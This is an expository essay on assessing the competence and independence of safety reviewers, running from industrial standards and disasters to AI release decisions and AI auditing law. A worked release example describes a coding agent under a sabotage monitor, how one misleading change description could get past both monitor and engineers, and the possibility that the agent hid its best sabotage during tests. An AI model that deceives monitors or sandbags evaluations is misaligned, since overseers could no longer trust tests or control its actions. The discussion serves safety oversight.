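Generowicz notes that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 specifies how a company should define or assess competence. According to Primatech's *Process Safety Competence and the IEC 61511 Standard*, the second edition of IEC 61511 does require a procedure for managing competence and periodic assessments of individuals, but it sets no pass mark. No single test could suit both a traffic light programmer and a refinery manager, but without a common pass mark, two companies can both comply while one accepts people the other would reject.

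An AI company could borrow these methods but probably couldn't claim to meet the standard. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) sorts AI software into three classes. It covers software that engineers can develop with existing safety methods, and a more difficult class if they meet additional requirements. It doesn't cover the third class, AI for which engineers don't yet know of adequate methods. Large language models would most likely belong in that class.

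### How independent must an assessor be?

Before a safety system goes into use, someone must judge whether it will reduce the risk as much as it should. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) describes this as an investigation that ends with a recommendation to accept the system, accept it with qualifications, or reject it. Assessors need to be competent and to have some independence from the people whose work they are judging. IEC 61508 sets the minimum level of independence according to how much harm a failure could do.

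| Typical worst consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A person outside the work being assessed |
| Permanent serious injury, or one death | The same, or a separate department if the system is novel or complex |
| Several deaths | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the system is novel or complex |
| Very many deaths | A separate organisation |

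An independent person may work in the same team but must have no direct responsibility for the work. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation has its own management and resources. The standard uses a similar scale for designing and building the electronic system itself, based on how reliable the system must be.

Novelty matters because an assessor can compare a familiar design with earlier ones. With a new technology, the assessor may share the designers' untested assumptions, which an outsider is slightly more likely to question.

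On this scale, a frontier AI model that could help someone cause a pandemic would need an assessor from another organisation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could count as a separate department at best, and even that is doubtful because the executive it advises appoints its members.

The draft third edition extends minimum levels of independence to people who do other checks, including verification (whether each stage of the work meets its requirements) and validation (whether the finished system meets its safety requirements).

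These rules still let a company choose and pay its own assessor, and Bazerman's experiment with auditors suggests that such a tie can bias even honest people. Independence doesn't make an assessor competent either, and an outsider usually knows less about the system than its designers do. A group of British engineering bodies therefore wrote separate competence criteria for assessors, the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013).

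### How a competence management system works

A competence management system is an organisation's procedure for defining, assessing, recording and maintaining the competence of its staff. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published guidance on such systems, *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), with the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and the British Computer Society. The guidance is voluntary, but a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with British law. Its structure comes from earlier railway guidance, a later edition of which is the Office of Rail and Road's *Developing and maintaining staff competence* (2016).

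The company starts by listing the activities in which a mistake could endanger someone, including rare ones such as emergencies. It considers whether it could make each activity depend less on the competence of the person doing it, for example by adding an automatic check. It then groups the activities into roles and writes down the knowledge, skills, experience and behaviour that each role needs. It does the same for managers, including those who affect safety mainly through commercial and financial decisions.

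HSE illustrates the next step with an experienced software designer who can show an assessor a good specification he wrote for a car factory, but has never designed an emergency shutdown system. The two jobs use similar equipment and programming languages but involve different hazards, so his experience only partly transfers. The company might let him design shutdown software under supervision for a year, then reassess him.

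The assessor should have no conflict of interest and agree with the practitioner beforehand on which criteria the assessment will cover. The assessor then records which criteria the practitioner met and in what context, any restrictions on the practitioner's work, and the date the assessment expires. The record also includes the assessor's name, which makes it a little harder to approve someone without thinking.

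From then on, the company should give him only work that his record covers, and let him refuse anything else. This rule would be useful for an AI company under deadline pressure. Someone it had assessed as competent to review cybersecurity tests could decline to approve a biological weapons evaluation without having to argue that the evaluation was bad.

Competence can also fade without anyone noticing. HSE describes how people start out unaware of what they can't do, become aware of it, learn to do it, and eventually do it out of habit. They may then pick up bad habits or fall behind a changing technology, and again be unaware of their limits. Between assessments, supervisors therefore watch for repeated mistakes or lack of practice. The company also reconsiders a person's competence when their responsibilities change.

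If someone performs badly, the company has to find out why before it decides what to do. The cause may be illness, a poor leader or commercial pressure to cut corners, and in those cases another training course won't help much. Senior managers regularly review the whole system, perhaps once a year, using findings from audits and any failures. The managers and assessors who run the system must also be assessed.

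### Three levels of practitioner

HSE's guidance leaves companies to choose their own criteria for competence. The IET published a set in 1999 and revised it in 2007, and Generowicz describes it in detail. The IET's criteria cover 12 areas of work, from hazard analysis to maintenance, with three levels of competence for each.

A supervised practitioner knows enough about good practice to do the work without overburdening the person who checks it. A practitioner can work without detailed supervision. An expert understands why people do things a certain way, knows how earlier systems failed, and can take overall responsibility, including in new situations and under pressure.

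The evidence required depends on the level of competence. For example, one project management criterion is finding out what a safety project covers and what depends on it. Supervised practitioners can meet it by naming the main kinds of information needed and describing how people get them. Practitioners and experts must produce design documents, working notes or minutes that show how this information was collected on real projects. Because both levels require the same evidence for this criterion, other evidence must distinguish experts from practitioners.

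The IET's criteria for people who write safety software cover seven tasks, such as interpreting requirements, coding and testing, and four attributes, two of which (team working and openness) are behavioural. The table applies five of these eleven elements to a programmer of shutdown systems for gas plants. Its examples of evidence are illustrative and follow the IET's pattern.

| Element | Supervised practitioner | Practitioner |
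|---|---|---|
| Interpreting safety requirements | Explains what "close the valve within two seconds" demands of the program | Shows a question she raised about an ambiguous requirement, and the answer |
| Analysing the code | Describes common faults and how to look for them | Shows review notes on faults she found in a colleague's program |
| Knowledge of the application | Names the main hazards of a gas plant | Shows a design she changed because of one of them |
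| Team working | Explains who needs to know about a late change | Colleagues confirm that she told them about one |
| Openness | Says which parts of her work she is unsure of | Shows an error of her own that she reported before anyone else found it |

Openness is the hardest of these to assess, because the records contain only the errors that a practitioner admitted. If she has never reported one, she may be very careful or may be hiding her errors. An assessor could look at faults that other people later found in her work, and ask both her and those people what she knew at the time.

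Someone being assessed as an expert would need stronger evidence than either column gives, for example from a project that used an unfamiliar technology or one in which several things went wrong at once. To judge the expert's openness, the assessor might ask junior colleagues what happened when they told the expert she was wrong.

### What does a certificate prove?

Many engineers have a personal certificate in functional safety, the branch of engineering that IEC 61508 covers. Generowicz compares the main international schemes as they stood around 2012. The most demanding examination, for the title of Certified Functional Safety Expert, had a pass mark of 80%. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland required a degree or equivalent, three years' experience, and a pass in an examination after a course of about three days. The International Society of Automation set multiple-choice tests,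 and stated that its certificates recognised education and did not indicate competence.

Generowicz says that none of these is the best measure of competence. An examination can test whether someone understands the standards or can calculate a failure rate, but it isn't a practical way to test whether they can lead a team, get clear requirements from a customer, or judge how far to trust a set of failure data.

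The *Quali-SIL Reference Framework* (2011) sets out the full rules of a certification scheme run by INERIS, the French industrial safety institute. A candidate for the title of functional safety engineer needs two years' experience, takes a three-and-a-half-day course, and must score at least 75% in a three-and-a-half-hour exam. Maintenance staff need one year's experience and take a two-day course. The certificate lasts five years, and INERIS can renew it after reviewing what the person has done in that time.

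INERIS calls this a "competency certificate", but it attests only that the person knows IEC 61511 and can implement it. Certificate holders and their employers must themselves make sure that the holder has the skills for their particular field. The trainer who teaches the course also conducts the evaluation, and at least 60% of the participants in a session should pass. This weakens the assessment because it gives the trainer a reason to teach to the examination, even though INERIS reviews the results before it issues a certificate.

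HSE treats certificates as evidence that can shorten an employer's own assessment but can't replace it. The employer should ask whether the test examined behaviour in real situations and whether it came straight after the course, because passing while the material is fresh is weak evidence of what someone will remember in three years.

Assessing people's work tests what they do on the job more directly than a multiple-choice exam does, but it is harder to do reliably. At Generowicz's company, I&E Systems, people first claim elements of competence, and a qualified assessor then checks the evidence for each claim. The evidence must be relevant and recent, cover all the criteria, and be the candidate's own work. The assessor has a fair amount of latitude in deciding what to accept, so two assessors might disagree about whether a set of meeting minutes shows leadership, even though they would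 nearly always give a multiple-choice paper the same score. It is also hard to tell what each person contributed to a document that six people wrote.

On balance, an employer should prefer evidence from work for any role that involves judgement, and use examinations to check knowledge. The argument for this is stronger than the data. Generowicz says the IET's criteria have worked well, but he gives no error or accident rates, and he is describing a system his own company had used since 2004.

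### After Grenfell: behaviour becomes part of the law

On June 14, 2017, a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding that contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, led a review of the building rules. In *Building a Safer Future* (2018), she found that people in the industry often didn't know the rules, and that some ignored them to build as quickly and cheaply as possible.

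More training would reduce ignorance but not indifference. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, also described failures that went beyond a lack of knowledge. It accused the makers of the cladding and insulation of systematic dishonesty, and found that everyone involved in choosing the materials had thought someone else was responsible for checking their safety.

Since October 2023, anyone who designs or carries out building work in England must have the skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours that the work requires, and a company must have the organisational capability. The British Standards Institution has written more detailed standards for particular roles, such as the principal designer, who must plan and co-ordinate the design work so that the building complies with the regulations. These standards also cover behaviours, including acting ethically and recognising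 the limits of one's own competence.

The law requires a client who appoints a designer or contractor to take all reasonable steps to make sure that they are competent, but it doesn't set a test of behaviour. For higher-risk buildings, broadly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, the client must also keep a written record of these steps and ask about serious sanctions in the past five years. In practice, clients have to rely largely on references, interviews, past projects and membership of professional registers.

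This is a weak check on indifference, because a client who wants a cheap building may be happy with a contractor who doesn't ask awkward questions. Past sanctions are more objective, but they identify only the people who were caught.

The rules are stricter for building inspectors, who check other people's work. Since 2024 they have had to register with the Building Safety Regulator, and they must pass an assessment by an independent body before they can work unsupervised. They also have to renew their registration every four years and follow a code of conduct. The code doesn't measure their behaviour in advance, but the regulator can remove them from the register for breaking it.

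AI companies could learn from the wording of the English rules. If a job description lists only knowledge and experience, a manager may struggle to justify rejecting a brilliant but evasive reviewer. If the company also defines candour as part of competence, the manager can ask for evidence of it, but will need better evidence than a client usually has about a builder.

### When the records are complete and the competence is missing

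The main objection to competence management systems is that a company can keep perfect records about people who don't understand their work. This happened at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, where an explosion on September 25, 1998, killed two workers. A flow of warm oil had stopped, and a large steel vessel became so cold that it turned brittle. When the operators restarted the flow, the vessel broke and released a cloud of gas.

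The operators at Longford had been through Esso's training and tests. In *Lessons from Longford* (2000), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes one whose assessor passed him for correctly answering that an automatic valve closed to prevent "thermal damage". The operator later told the Royal Commission into the accident that he hadn't really understood what this meant. HSE lists Longford among the disasters to which poor management of competence contributed.

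A follow-up question, such as what happens to very cold steel when it warms suddenly, might have exposed the gap. HSE also advises companies to cover infrequent tasks and emergencies in their assessments, which makes it harder to pass knowing only the daily routine. Monitoring people's work also helps, but it might have revealed little at Longford, where the operators could do their normal jobs well enough.

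Auditors can miss this problem if they look only at the paperwork. A signed form for every employee doesn't show that the employees are competent. HSE therefore asks auditors to check whether the competence system achieves its aims, as well as whether staff follow its procedures. The 61508 Association makes a similar distinction for safety systems, where an audit checks whether people follow the procedures and only an assessment judges whether the system is safe.

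An outside assessor can check competence records by re-examining a random sample of people without seeing their earlier results. If one record in ten at a large company is wrong, a sample of 20 people has about an 88% chance of including at least one person with a wrong record (1 − 0.9²⁰). A check this small is practical to repeat every year, but it works only if the outside assessor asks better questions than the first assessor did.

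Adding more criteria and forms can make competence assessment worse. The IET published a very detailed code of practice in 2015, which many people found daunting, according to The 61508 Association. In 2022 the IET published a simpler framework for companies that were just starting. An assessor who has to fill in 60 boxes for each person has less time to find out what that person means by a term such as "thermal damage".

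## How can one check that a decision-maker understands the safety case?

The operator at Longford passed his assessment by repeating a phrase he didn't understand. An executive who approves an AI release could do the same with a safety case.

A good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this evidence is becoming less reliable. Developers work in a hurry, which leaves less time to examine a case, and AI tools can draft coherent documents even if nobody has understood them. Only reading a case before approving it is even weaker evidence of understanding than writing it.

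Readers of a safety case may not notice that they don't understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how everyday devices such as zips work until they have to explain them step by step. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that reviewers can likewise mistake a text's fluency for their own understanding, and notice only when someone asks them to explain an assumption.

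### The Personal Understanding Statement

Bloomfield proposed that decision-makers write down what they understand, in a form that others can test. Barrett and colleagues developed this in detail as the Personal Understanding Statement. Its top claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB." UB, the Understanding Basis, is the safety case plus an analysis of whether its argument is consistent, rests on evidence, and fits what outsiders know, and whether its simplifications are true enough for this decision.

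The decision-maker has to understand four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough
- the system in context, meaning the model together with its permissions, safeguards, users and surroundings
- the decision, including what it is for and what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of decision frame, meaning why the company is making this decision rather than a different one

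A mistake about the frame can make the rest useless. For example, an executive may fully understand why a model is safe enough to release to everyone on Monday, but never have asked why the release has to include everyone or happen on Monday. Barrett and colleagues therefore fail the whole statement if its frame is inadequate.

For each of the four, the decision-maker shows five capabilities, which makes 20 combinations. They can trace how the main claims follow from the evidence (reason), put the argument in their own words (explain), say what happens to the argument if something changes (predict), find its weak points (challenge), and say how the case or the decision would have to change (revise).

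Nobody can do all of this for every part of a long safety case, so the statement labels each part. "Direct grasp" means the decision-maker can reconstruct and defend the part personally. "Warranted deference" means they can't, but they know what the part contributes and can give good reasons to trust the people who do understand it. "The safety team checked it" is a poor reason, much weaker than "Two statisticians outside the project got the same figure from the raw data."

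The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not fully understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item (not at all, only its role, partly or fully) and, separately, whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, they can leave the gap. Otherwise, they have to learn the item, find a good reason to defer to someone else, or postpone the decision. They also write down any unease they can't explain, and someone then looks for its cause.

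### A release decision worked through

Suppose Marta, who nearly released a model whose final version nobody had tested for sabotage, must now decide whether to give 400 business customers a coding agent on Monday. The safety case has three main parts. A second model monitors the agent and blocks suspicious changes. When testers had the agent attempt sabotage 100 times, the monitor caught 97 of the attempts. The customers' engineers then review every change for at least a day before it goes live. If something still goes wrong, the company can switch the agent off everywhere within 15 minutes.

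An assessor might test five of the 20 combinations like this:

| What Marta shows | Test question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the safety justification | "Close the document, turn off your AI assistant, and tell a colleague in sales why the agent won't sabotage a customer." | The colleague can repeat the argument correctly, including the three attempts that got through |
| Challenges the safety justification | "An AI system wrote this page, which concludes that we catch 99.9% of sabotage. What is wrong with it?" | She finds the flaw described below |
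| Predicts changes in the system | "A customer's agent starts making five times as many changes. Which claim weakens first?" | That the customer's engineers review every change properly |
| Reasons about the decision | "Which claim could be somewhat wrong without changing your decision?" | Switching off could take an hour, because changes wait a day for review anyway |
| Revises the frame | "What would make you start with 20 customers?" | A specific finding, such as the monitor missing ten of 100 new attacks |

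According to the machine-written page, the monitor misses 3% of sabotage, and the customers' engineers missed 3% in a separate test. The page multiplies the two rates (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009) to get 0.09% as the share of sabotage that gets past both. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the engineers are no worse than usual at spotting what the monitor missed. Both rely on the agent's own description of each change, so one misleading description could make both miss the sabotage. If the engineers miss everything that the monitor misses, the two together catch only 97%. To pass, Marta has to find this problem without a hint, but she doesn't need to use the word "independence".

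Her register might look like this:

| What Marta doesn't understand | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent's neural network produces code | Only its role | No, because the case relies on safeguards outside the network | Records it and moves on |
| How the testers estimated the engineers' error rate | Only its role | Yes | Defers to an outside statistician who repeated the analysis |
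| How fast customers could remove bad code already in their products | Not at all | Yes | Asks three customers to rehearse it |
| Whether the agent recognised the test and hid its best sabotage | Partly | Yes | Cannot defer, because nobody knows |

The last entry should stop the Monday release. Marta could wait for better tests, or she could let 20 customers use the agent only to suggest code, which their own engineers must rewrite and enter by hand. A hidden ability to sabotage would do less damage with that restriction, so she would need to know less about it.

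### What the two trials showed

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four people spent 12 weeks playing safety experts and decision-makers. They started from Google DeepMind's published argument that the model couldn't scheme (secretly pursue its own aims) well enough to cause severe harm inside Google. That argument turned out to rely partly on Google's oversight, which customers don't get with the model.

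The team could not justify deploying the agent as first planned. They limited it to product developers, added controls, and finally replaced the deployment decision with a smaller one about whether to keep paying for controls and evidence. Barrett and colleagues consider their main finding to be that trying to show sufficient understanding improved both the design and the decision. A thorough ordinary safety review might have done the same, and there was no comparison team working without the method.

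The team also devised 33 tests, which cover every combination except revising the safety justification. In one of the better tests, an expert secretly prepares six changes to the system, and the decision-maker has to predict the effects of at least five. In another, the decision-maker looks for two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are. Other tests are weaker, including five that the decision-maker marks personally.

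The trial shows that people can write such tests, but nobody took them, so it does not show that those who pass understand more or decide better than those who fail.

Filling in the register turned up gaps, even though the team members had built the safety case themselves. One admitted not understanding how the case arrived at its target probability of 1 in 10,000, on which the decision depended. The case contained no derivation of that figure. Another found the argument suspiciously complete and wrote that it "can produce the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives". The register for the choice of frame was empty, and an assessor should probably treat an empty register as a reason to ask more questions.

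The second trial applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. The decision was whether governments should sign a treaty against building it. The team sketched an Understanding Basis but ran out of time before writing a statement. They read the book as arguing that such an AI is possible, would not share our interests, could overpower us, and would give us no second chance. Someone could accept all of that and still need to know whether a treaty is the best remedy and whether it has to come now. Barrett and colleagues think the book argues those two points far less fully.

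### How an AI draft can narrow the analysis

A decision-maker could understand a safety case completely and still miss a hazard that its writers never thought of. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that AI assistance can make such omissions more likely, depending on when the engineer sees the AI's work.

Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of a system's hazards, and an AI tool would find 65%. If they worked separately, what each missed was unrelated, and they pooled their lists, they would find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85, or about 95%. In practice the engineer usually reads the AI's list first, and Siddique names four ways in which this weakens her own search:

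- The list shapes her idea of what counts as a hazard, which leaves 80% of the possibilities open to her.
- She spends most of her effort checking the list, which leaves 30% for looking beyond it.
- She doubts herself when she finds something that the AI didn't, and keeps only 70% of those findings.
- Her managers see how fast the AI works and cut her time to 60%.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. She therefore finds only about a tenth of what she would otherwise have added, and the total is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68%, which is lower than it would have been without the tool.

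The argument holds only if the engineer keeps every real hazard on the AI's list, the four effects multiply, and spending 30% of her effort on searching yields only 30% of the findings. The last condition is doubtful because people tend to find the obvious hazards first.

Siddique chose the numbers for illustration and did not measure them. If each of the four effects left 90% instead, the total would be 84.5%, almost exactly the total without the AI tool. The paper also states that reading the tool's list first does no harm only if the tool finds at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's own formula puts that threshold at about 84%.

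Siddique recommends deciding separately for each project activity how people and the AI should work together. For example, the engineer could finish her own analysis before asking the AI what she missed. In that order, the same engineer and tool find 90%. That figure assumes she keeps all her time. If her managers cut it to 60% as before, her own search finds 51%, and the AI's suggestions raise the total to about 67%, no better than if she had read the AI's list first. A company that changes the order of work but still shortens the schedule may therefore gain nothing.

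People and the AI can also work separately and combine their results afterwards, for which Siddique reports 88%. That figure is for three engineers, while the 68% is for one. Three engineers who all read the AI's list first would reach about 73%, so working separately still does much better in the model, but by less than the paper's table suggests.

Siddique's empirical support comes from other kinds of work. It includes research on people who rely too heavily on automated advice, and an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. I find the direction of the effect believable, but nobody has measured its size among safety engineers. An AI company could get a first estimate by giving two groups of engineers an old system whose faults it knows, and showing only one group an AI draft.

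The problem would remain even with better AI tools. If the tool found 95% of the hazards, the tool and engineer together would find more than the 85% she finds alone, but on Siddique's numbers her review would add less than half a percentage point. Her signature would then be very little evidence that a person had understood the analysis.

### Does working with AI weaken a reviewer's skill?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers, most of them experienced, who had to learn an unfamiliar library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code for them, but this group did not finish significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which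 is close to what a safety reviewer does.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write the code and then made sure they understood it averaged 86%, while averages for the three least thoughtful ways of using it ranged from 24% to 39%. But these groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions.

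An experiment with novice programmers is stronger evidence that explaining helps. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) compares two groups that built the same program with the same AI model. Only one group had to explain the AI's code while building. When both groups later tried to repair the program, the group that had explained the code failed about half as often, a difference of 38 percentage points. This is the nearest thing to evidence for the tests in a Personal Understanding Statement, and it suggests that the tests might build understanding as well as measure it. However, novices repairing a small program are very different from executives reading a safety case.

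*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

These studies measure how well people learn something new. There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

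The studies of learning may be more relevant to AI safety, because a reviewer has to relearn much of the system with each new model. A reviewer who lets an AI tool summarise every safety case could stay competent on the previous model without properly learning the new one.

No one knows whether this is happening on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the datasets with millions of records of AI use don't measure learning, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

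An employer can't tell from finished work which employees have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an observational study that follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025, starts from the premise that two programmers with very different skill can produce the same AI-assisted output. Its results are consistent with AI-free contests revealing that difference in skill. The same problem affects anyone who assesses people by their documents, including employers who use the IET's practitioner levels. This is a good reason to have reviewers defend at least part of a safety case without AI, even if they will always have AI at work.

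### Cost and rehearsed answers

If each of the 33 RobotCorp tests took an hour to sit and another to set and mark, one decision would need 66 hours, half of them the decision-maker's. A company that releases a model every month won't do that, and a chief executive who had to would probably hand the tests to an assistant. The assessor could instead test only the points that the decision depends on, according to the register, and after the first release, only what has changed. Barrett and colleagues also want people to use the statement throughout the work, which spreads out the hours and exposes gaps while there is still time to act on them.

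Decision-makers can rehearse too, with coaching from their staff. An AI tool could also write a convincing Personal Understanding Statement in a minute, which would recreate the problem the statement is meant to solve. The written statement is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the decision-maker also answers live questions.

Predictions about changes the assessor has kept secret are much harder to prepare than explanations, which are the easiest answers to memorise. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be especially important to test. But with only six predictions, each about whether a claim survives a change, someone who guesses will get at least five right about 11% of the time. Someone who understands the system well enough to be right 80% of the time will get fewer than five right about a third of the time. The assessor should therefore also ask for the reasoning,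 and collect predictions over several releases, as one would to measure calibration.

In the RobotCorp tests, the project group often judges the answers, and people who work for the decision-maker may be reluctant to tell her that she has failed. An outside assessor could make the hidden changes and plant the errors, but would need to know the system well enough to make them convincing.

### Systems that no one person can understand

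A frontier model and its safeguards may be too complicated for any one person to understand, which would make the statement's top claim false for everyone. Understanding doesn't require every detail, though, which partly resolves the problem. Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that a simplified model can improve understanding if it is true enough for the purpose. Marta can treat the monitor as a filter that misses 3% of sabotage, as long as she knows when that figure stops being reliable.

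A decision-maker has to defer to others on the parts of the safety case she cannot assess herself, and those people may be deferring as well. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. They leave open how the executive could show that such a chain is sound. If each of the three links independently had a 90% chance of being sound, the whole chain would have about a 73% chance.

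An assessor could pick one important claim and follow it down the chain of deference until they find someone who can defend it directly, though sometimes nobody can. One of the RobotCorp tests is what the decision-maker would do if they learned that the technical team hadn't understood a risk either. Deference is harder to justify for a new kind of system, because nobody has had the chance to become an expert on it yet.

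Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing that one cannot understand a system is useful. How useful depends on what the safety case claims. A decision-maker can accept that nobody knows how the agent thinks if the case relies on keeping the agent away from anything it could damage, but this ignorance is a reason to refuse the release if the case relies on the agent not wanting to do damage.

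## What do AI companies and AI laws require of these people today?

In late December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead its work on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The job paid $555,000 a year plus shares, and Sam Altman warned applicants that it would be stressful. The advertisement is a useful record of what one developer looks for, because developers rarely describe senior safety posts so publicly.

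The new head would build tests of dangerous capabilities, oversee safeguards and make sure test results inform launch decisions. OpenAI wanted deep technical expertise in a field such as machine learning or security, and experience with rigorous evaluations and leading technical teams. Candidates also had to be comfortable making high-stakes technical judgements under uncertainty, and able to get research, product and policy staff to agree on safety decisions.

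Comfort is a poor selection criterion because an overconfident person may feel more of it than a well-calibrated one. Agreement can also be a bad sign, as it was among Thiokol's managers the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI's listed qualifications did not include a record of past judgements or experience of recommending a delay that colleagues didn't want, though its interviewers may have asked about both.

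In February 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro for the job and called him by far the best candidate he had met. Scandinaro had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, which fits the technical requirements. Altman did not explain how OpenAI had assessed Scandinaro's judgement, so outsiders have only Altman's word that he meets the other requirements.

Other developers' advertisements have a similar balance, though the most comparable ones are for researchers, who produce evidence but don't decide on releases. In 2025, Anthropic wanted research engineers for its alignment team who had significant engineering experience and some familiarity with safety research, helped with work outside their job description, and cared about the effects of AI. Google DeepMind's safety team wanted applicants who had extensive research experience with deep learning, communicated clearly, and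 could show they had thought about how to reduce the risks. Caring about the risks is relevant to Rest's model of moral behaviour, but almost any applicant will claim to care about them.

The developers' published safety frameworks give even less detail about the people who approve a release. They name posts and committees but set no qualifications for the final decision-maker. At OpenAI, that person is the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, and a board may choose a chief executive for many reasons besides judgement about risk. Anthropic sets conditions for the outside experts who review its Risk Reports, but those experts only advise.

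Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 rating of twelve frameworks gave overall scores between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Their governance criteria mostly concern structure, such as who owns a risk and who can challenge a decision, so a company could raise its score considerably without checking whether these people are good at their jobs.

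### European law: overseers and evaluators

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets clearer requirements for a recruiter who supervises software that ranks job applicants than for the executive who releases the model behind it. Ranking applicants is a "high-risk" use, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

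Under Article 14, these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

This is a sensible list, and it requires overseers to have authority as well as skill. But the employer decides whether the overseer is competent, and the Act requires no exam. The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027 for uses like recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

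Article 4, on "AI literacy", covers far more people. The original version required companies that supply or use AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient understanding of it, depending on the staff's training and how they use AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. Neither version requires testing, and the Commission told employers in its guidance on the original that they didn't need to measure what their staff knew.

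The Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes how a company can show that it complies, and contains the most specific European rules on evaluators. Companies that sign it agree to use teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications are a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience.

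Signatories should generally bring in outside evaluators as well. The evaluators need to have significant expertise in the relevant risk, be skilled and experienced in testing models, and have good information security. If the company searches early and still can't find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without them, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. That exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also lets the company judge whether its own search was good enough.

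One commitment in the Code comes close to a requirement about judgement. Signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for severe risks take a "reasoned and balanced" approach to them. They can do this by letting staff challenge decisions or by running anonymous staff surveys. A survey could reveal that staff are afraid to speak, but not whether the executive listens to them.

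The EU AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that can warn the Commission about dangerous models to have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. It does not require objectivity of the person who approves a model's release.

### California registers auditors and designates verifiers

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register, and SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status called "independent verification organisation".

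According to the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, only registered auditors may offer or carry out "covered" audits from January 1, 2029. These audits check the controls a company needs to comply with California law. The definition seems to leave out much model testing. For example, a laboratory that measures how well a model can design a pathogen may not be checking compliance with any California law.

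To register, auditors must give the state their contact details, the laws under which they audit, their services and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. They must also list any relevant certifications, but apparently they can register without any. According to Mondaq, they must report significant changes within 90 days and keep audit records for at least ten years. The register will therefore help the state find an auditor after something goes wrong, but being listed on it is weak evidence that an auditor is competent.

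The rules on independence are firmer. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't review its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the previous 12 months. Auditors can't look for a job with the client during an audit.

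An earlier version of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, according to CalMatters. The final ban applies only during the audit. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer can therefore apply the day after delivering the report, and may have written the report with that job in mind.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, choose suitable measures, and employ people with sufficient technical expertise. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, leaves the agency to decide what "sufficient" means. The agency can later suspend an organisation for false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, or conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence.

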